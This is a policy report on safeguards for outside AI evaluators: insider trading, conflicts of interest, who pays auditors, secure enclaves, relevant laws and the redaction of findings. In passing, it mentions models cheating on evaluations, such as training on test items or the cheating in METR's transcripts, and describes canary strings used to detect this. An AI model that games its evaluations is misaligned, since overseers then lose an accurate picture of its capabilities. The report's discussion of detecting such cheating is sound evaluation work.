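No developer could buy into METR as Meta bought into Scale, because a non-profit has no shares to sell. A developer could still hire METR's researchers, who would bring most of what they had learned with them.

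## Safeguards against misuse of what organisers learn

Financial auditors have long had rules for staff who join a company they inspected, own its shares or depend on its fees. AI testers are now adopting these rules. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a September 2026 promise by frontier developers to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to their training, testing and deployment. That promise increased the need for such rules, because a tester with this access will learn far more than one who spends three weeks with a finished model.

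### Private gain

A confidentiality agreement forbids testers from revealing what they learn. A limit on use, like OpenAI's rule that testers may use information only for the contracted work, also covers testers who reveal nothing but use what they learned to buy shares or quietly steer a new employer away from a failed idea. Both duties are common and easy to impose, but enforcing them depends on someone noticing a breach. HackerOne caught its dishonest employee only because a customer became suspicious.

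Cooling-off periods deal with people who change jobs. The US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want waiting periods for people who move between AI testers and developers, in either direction.

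Waiting periods work best for information that becomes outdated. An unreleased model's score is of little use a year later, but knowing that a training method failed might still be useful. Waiting periods are a heavy burden in a field with few experts and rapidly rising pay. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let a recent employee of a developer do a narrow technical task on an audit that someone else leads, provided the auditor publicly explains the exception.

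They make a similar compromise on shares. A lead auditor should own none in the company under audit, while other team members should disclose theirs. Many of the people best qualified to test frontier models used to work for a developer and still hold its shares, which are hard to sell quickly while the company is private. A total ban could leave too few auditors. Indirect holdings would also complicate a ban, since an ordinary pension fund may own part of Google or Microsoft. Bonuses can create the same conflict. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns about assessors whose bonuses depend on a developer's financial performance.

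### Inside information about listed developers

In the United States, the law on insider trading rests mainly on Rule 10b-5, which forbids fraud in buying or selling securities. The rule can apply to a tester who has never worked for the developer. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court held that outsiders commit fraud if they secretly trade on information that someone entrusted to them. O'Hagan, a lawyer whose firm represented a company planning a takeover, made more than $4.3 million by trading in the target's securities.

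A tester breaks this rule only if the information is non-public and "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and the tester breaches a duty of trust or confidence. Under a related rule, 10b5-2, agreeing to keep information confidential creates that duty, so testers who sign a non-disclosure agreement to get access also come under insider-trading law.

If a tester finds a fault serious enough to make a listed developer postpone its main product by six months, selling the developer's shares before the announcement would very probably be illegal. If the tester tipped off a friend in return for a personal benefit and the friend knowingly traded on the tip, both could be liable. It is less clear whether trading on a small change in one benchmark score would be illegal, especially at a company like Google that earns most of its money from other products.

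A confidentiality agreement may not bar organisers from trading on what they learn. In 2009 a federal judge dismissed a case against the investor Mark Cuban, reasoning that a promise to keep information secret was not a promise not to trade on it. An appeals court revived the case and a jury later cleared Cuban, so the legal question remained unsettled. A contract that also limits use of the information to the testing work largely removes the doubt.

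From mid-August to late October 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal data while preparing to list its shares, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR published its findings on 5 November but had to leave out much of its evidence. Anthropic then sold shares at $83, and they first traded at $111.50, according to InsiderPrint's *Anthropic Goes Public. Now Its Safety Promise Goes on Trial* (2026). METR's team therefore held unpublished information about a company whose shares the public was about to buy. Nobody has accused the team of trading on it, and the evidence might not have been clear enough to count as material.

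A tester might also trade in another company's shares. In 2024 a jury found a drug company's employee liable for buying options in a similar company after learning that his own employer was about to be sold. His employer's policy forbade staff to use its information to trade in other companies. Someone who learned that an unreleased OpenAI model was far ahead of Google's could similarly trade in Google's shares, so a tester's rules should cover competitors and suppliers as well as the company it is testing.

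The STOCK Act of 2012 also covers government testers, including staff at CAISI and the NSA. It confirms that federal employees may not use non-public information from their jobs for private profit. European market-abuse rules are broader in that they bar trading on inside information by anyone who knows, or should know, that they have it, even if they broke no promise to get it. However, these rules mainly protect securities traded in Europe.

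Banks and law firms supplement insider-trading law with restricted lists of companies whose shares their staff may not trade. A testing organisation could keep a similar list at little expense. Neither the lists nor the law would stop a tester from using a secret to plan research or get a better job.

### Biased results

AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, is meant to keep developers from influencing the findings. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs, published it in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. METR, the RAND research institute and SecureBio, which tests models for biological dangers, were also founding members. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the European AI Office endorsed the standard's key provisions.

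An evaluator that follows AEF-1 completes a checklist about its access, conflicts of interest, freedom to choose its methods, and openness about results. The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and payment must not depend on the findings. Evaluators should step aside if they or their immediate family directly own shares in the developer.

SecureBio applies the standard to every model it assesses. It accepts payment for some tests and discloses which ones in its public reports. A developer can ask it to remove confidential business information but cannot use redaction to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. When SecureBio removes something, it tells readers whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

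*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) notes that the checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, so it misses someone who left one of those companies last month or has a job offer from one. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the autumn assessment. METR disclosed the talks, but the correct answer to the checklist question was still "No". Medical journals also ask about recent years, and the scientific journal *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months.

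AEF-1 also allows a competitor to have a stake in the evaluator if the evaluator discloses it. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the previous year. If Anthropic still owns that stake, the standard requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

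AEF-1 includes a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, and a conscientious evaluator would count a job offer as one. But an evaluator with something to hide could answer every specific question truthfully and still look independent. Adding questions about the past four years and about job offers would take almost no effort.

Disclosure also has limits. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that the forum's twelve members share staff and donors with the industry and with one another. A reader who learns about these ties still can't tell whether they changed a conclusion. Barring everyone with such ties would remove much of the field's expertise, so it is probably better to bring in evaluators with other backgrounds to check the same evidence.

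### Who pays the auditor?

Financial auditing rules limit auditors' business ties to their clients, as well as requiring disclosure of those ties. Sarbanes–Oxley bars accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, so that an auditor does not risk losing a larger consulting contract by being strict. Brundage and colleagues want the same separation for AI, and say an auditor should not depend heavily on any single client for revenue.

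In other fields, regulators often start to worry when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Those limits would be hard to meet in frontier AI. A firm whose only clients were five developers paying equal fees would get 20% from each. It would need seven such clients to get below 15%, and ten to reach 10%. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that auditors could take on clients outside frontier AI.

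A limit on fees would still let developers choose their auditors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that failed to get the top rating for its mortgage securities from one agency could go to another, so agencies had a reason to be generous. Investors relied on the ratings and lost money when the housing market collapsed.

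Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay compulsory fees into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluator, so a developer unhappy with the result could not hire a different one next time. They base the proposal on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, created by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act to inspect auditors and funded by fees from listed companies and brokers. The proposal would need legislation, and whoever appointed the administrator would gain some of the influence that developers lost.

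The sums are small for a frontier developer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit lasting weeks to a few months would cost $300,000–600,000. One lasting many months, in which auditors gather most of the evidence themselves, might cost $1 million or more. They called for progress by the end of 2026 on new ways to pay for audits, but in November Kalkar and colleagues found that developers were still choosing and paying their evaluators. Staff of METR, Apollo and other testing organisations helped write *Frontier AI Auditing* and would benefit if audits became standard, but that interest doesn't count against rules that would mostly make their own work harder.

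Evaluators need more than money to be independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who designed the tests in twelve African evaluation projects and who controlled the computers, data, funding and models they needed. Evaluators who designed a test but did not control those resources never achieved more than partial independence. METR has much more money than most of these projects, but it also relies on developers for access to their unreleased models. A common fund would not end that reliance unless the law also guaranteed access.

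### Too much power in one place

An independent tester can still have too much power if it also writes the rules. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA has both roles. The Federation of American Scientists proposal would have the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres run by outside institutions, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the evaluations. Government agencies would keep the final decision. FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services, already works similarly.

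These centres have the necessary experts and secure buildings, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not need developers' money. An extra assessor would take time and money, and a review of up to 30 days leaves little room for delay. The proposal's main weakness is that the Pentagon, which the NSA belongs to, would appoint the assessors and already sponsors several of the centres. The assessors would be independent of OpenAI, but less clearly so of the NSA, whose work they would be checking.

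Thurnherr and colleagues find similar trade-offs in deciding who should write the tests. Government bodies can use classified information and don't depend on developers for income, but the work is expensive. Grants to outside groups encourage new methods and repeated checks but weaken government oversight. The case for government control is strong for hacking tests that use state secrets and weak for software engineering tests.

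Published criteria would also help with the choice of "trusted partners" that get models early. Under the federation's proposal, NIST would publish the qualifications after consulting the NSA and CISA. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), roughly 100 organisations had access in August 2026 without any published criteria. A hospital that was refused could not tell whether the reason was weak security or a lack of connections.

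De Mooy proposes publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review while keeping the tests secret. Governments took this approach to encryption export controls for decades, publishing the key lengths the controls covered. If a review ran out of time, the developer could release the model unless the government named a law that allowed it to intervene. The developer would get written reasons and could appeal to a different authority. Congress would get unclassified reports, and the public would get yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

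Of these measures, the default release would change the balance of power most, because officials could no longer delay a launch by not deciding. But it could also let a dangerous model go on sale because a testing team was short of staff. An appeal would need judges with both security clearance and technical knowledge, who are scarce. The yearly figures would be easy to produce and would reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker. The government's secret framework may already contain some of these protections, but outsiders can't rely on them.

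### Testing without exposing secrets

The simplest way to prevent leaks is to make testers work on the developer's premises or on monitored computers, as METR did at OpenAI's offices. Companies planning a merger use a more elaborate method, in which a "clean team" examines confidential files in a closed "clean room" and stays out of decisions where it could misuse them. An AI tester could similarly let three people read a model's raw reasoning and keep them off work for other developers. This is expensive for a small organisation, and people still remember what they read.

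SecureBio keeps some of its test questions private and compares models' scores on them with their scores on its other questions. It also puts "canary strings", distinctive pieces of text, into its tests. A model that can reproduce one has probably seen the test in training. SecureBio gives developers only summary scores for its private tests, so that they can't tell which tasks to train their models on. These precautions make cheating easier to detect but do not prevent it.

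A secure enclave could address both sides' concerns. It is a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden from the machine's owner while working on it. A test might run like this:

1. The developer and the tester agree on a program that will run the test and on what it may reveal.
2. The enclave loads the program and produces a signed statement of what it has loaded, which both sides check.
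3. The developer sends the model and the tester sends the questions, both encrypted.
4. The program runs the model on the questions and releases only the agreed results, such as an overall score.

An evaluation can be set up so that the developer does not see the questions and the tester does not see the model's internal numbers. Anthropic and AISI have tried this with PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, running on Nvidia H100 chips. Brundage and colleagues report that the trials had so far used only small systems not in commercial use.

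Besides the problems of speed and cost, a larger version would require both sides to trust the chip's maker. Researchers with physical access to the machine have broken several kinds of enclave, so a neutral host would be safer than the developer's own data centre.

More fundamentally, an overall score is often not enough. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, which it could examine only by reading transcripts. Releasing transcripts from the enclave would also release some of the developer's secrets. The method therefore suits tests with simple marking, such as multiple-choice questions, better than open-ended searches for dangerous behaviour, at least until a program that both sides trust can read the transcripts.

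### What the law requires

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model must be independent of AI developers. But Article 78 does not cover testers that developers hire on their own initiative. Those testers' duties come mainly from their contracts.

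The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, says more about private testers. Signatories should have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose systemic risks. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator. With so few evaluators, the second exemption could become common. When researchers study a model after its release, signatories may not block their findings for more than 30 business days without an exceptional reason, such as a material increase in risk.

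Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but Kalkar and colleagues list no authority that decides who qualifies. A developer may therefore be able to choose its own auditor, and the strength of the independence requirement will depend heavily on whether an audit fee counts as a financial tie.

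| Rule | Outside evaluation | Requirements for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | When the Commission decides to evaluate a model | Independence from developers; confidentiality |
| EU code of practice | Expected of signatories, with two exceptions | Independence, expertise, security and confidentiality |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory every year from 2028 | Competence and financial independence |
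| California SB 813 | Voluntary | Expertise, independence and documented methods to get state approval |

Illinois's law creates demand for audits but no official list of auditors, and California's is creating a list that no one has to use. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would combine the two approaches, with an assessment every six months by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses.

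Elsewhere, most rules let companies assess themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 90 of 136 provisions allowed or required self-assessment, while only 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party. Banking and data-protection regulators issued most of the rules on independence. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, the central bank's guidance calls for an annual outside review of cybersecurity at companies that supply AI to financial institutions.

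### Secrecy and the organiser's lead

Many of these safeguards keep information within a small group, which also lengthens that group's lead over everyone else. For example, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. To avoid helping other developers move faster, it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

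METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers knew where the gaps were, but they could not check METR's reasoning, and no date is set for METR's exclusive access to the missing evidence to end. Anthropic's explanation is plausible on safety grounds, since its chief executive had just called for slower progress across the industry, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position.

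Small differences between public and private versions can matter. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private report was just below two and that it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with the estimate, but only someone with the private version could see how close the estimate was to two. In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought that the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

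Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant power over what outside evaluators could publish, citing trade secrets, according to a Reuters report summarised in Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026). More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which would allow redaction only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety. "Intellectual property" could cover nearly everything Anthropic removed, so the time limit would probably restrict redaction more than the list of permitted reasons would.

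Delaying publication works well for information that is sensitive only for a short time. Once a model is on sale, hiding its test score protects nobody, which makes ARC Prize's 30-day limit easy to defend. Jailbreaks can keep working for much longer, so publishing one late could be almost as harmful as publishing it early.

Partial publication works better for secrets that stay sensitive for a long time. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the developer and an oversight body, combined findings without company names to those who write standards, and a short statement of results and limits to the public. The oversight body could then challenge the tester's judgement. But more people would hold the secrets, and each would have to follow the same rules on shares, job changes and confidentiality.

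Some information about a test is safe to publish in almost every case. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry ministry (ISED) asks evaluators to explain why they developed a test, which risks it covers and the contexts to which its results apply. It is harder to agree on what to publish about methods. According to AISI, members of the international network of government AI institutes noted that openness about methods can help people copy dangerous abilities, but did not settle what to share.

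Publishing late can also defeat the purpose. If Anthropic released the missing evidence in a year, most of its methods might be too old to help a competitor much, but people who bought its shares in November 2026 would have wanted to see it before buying.
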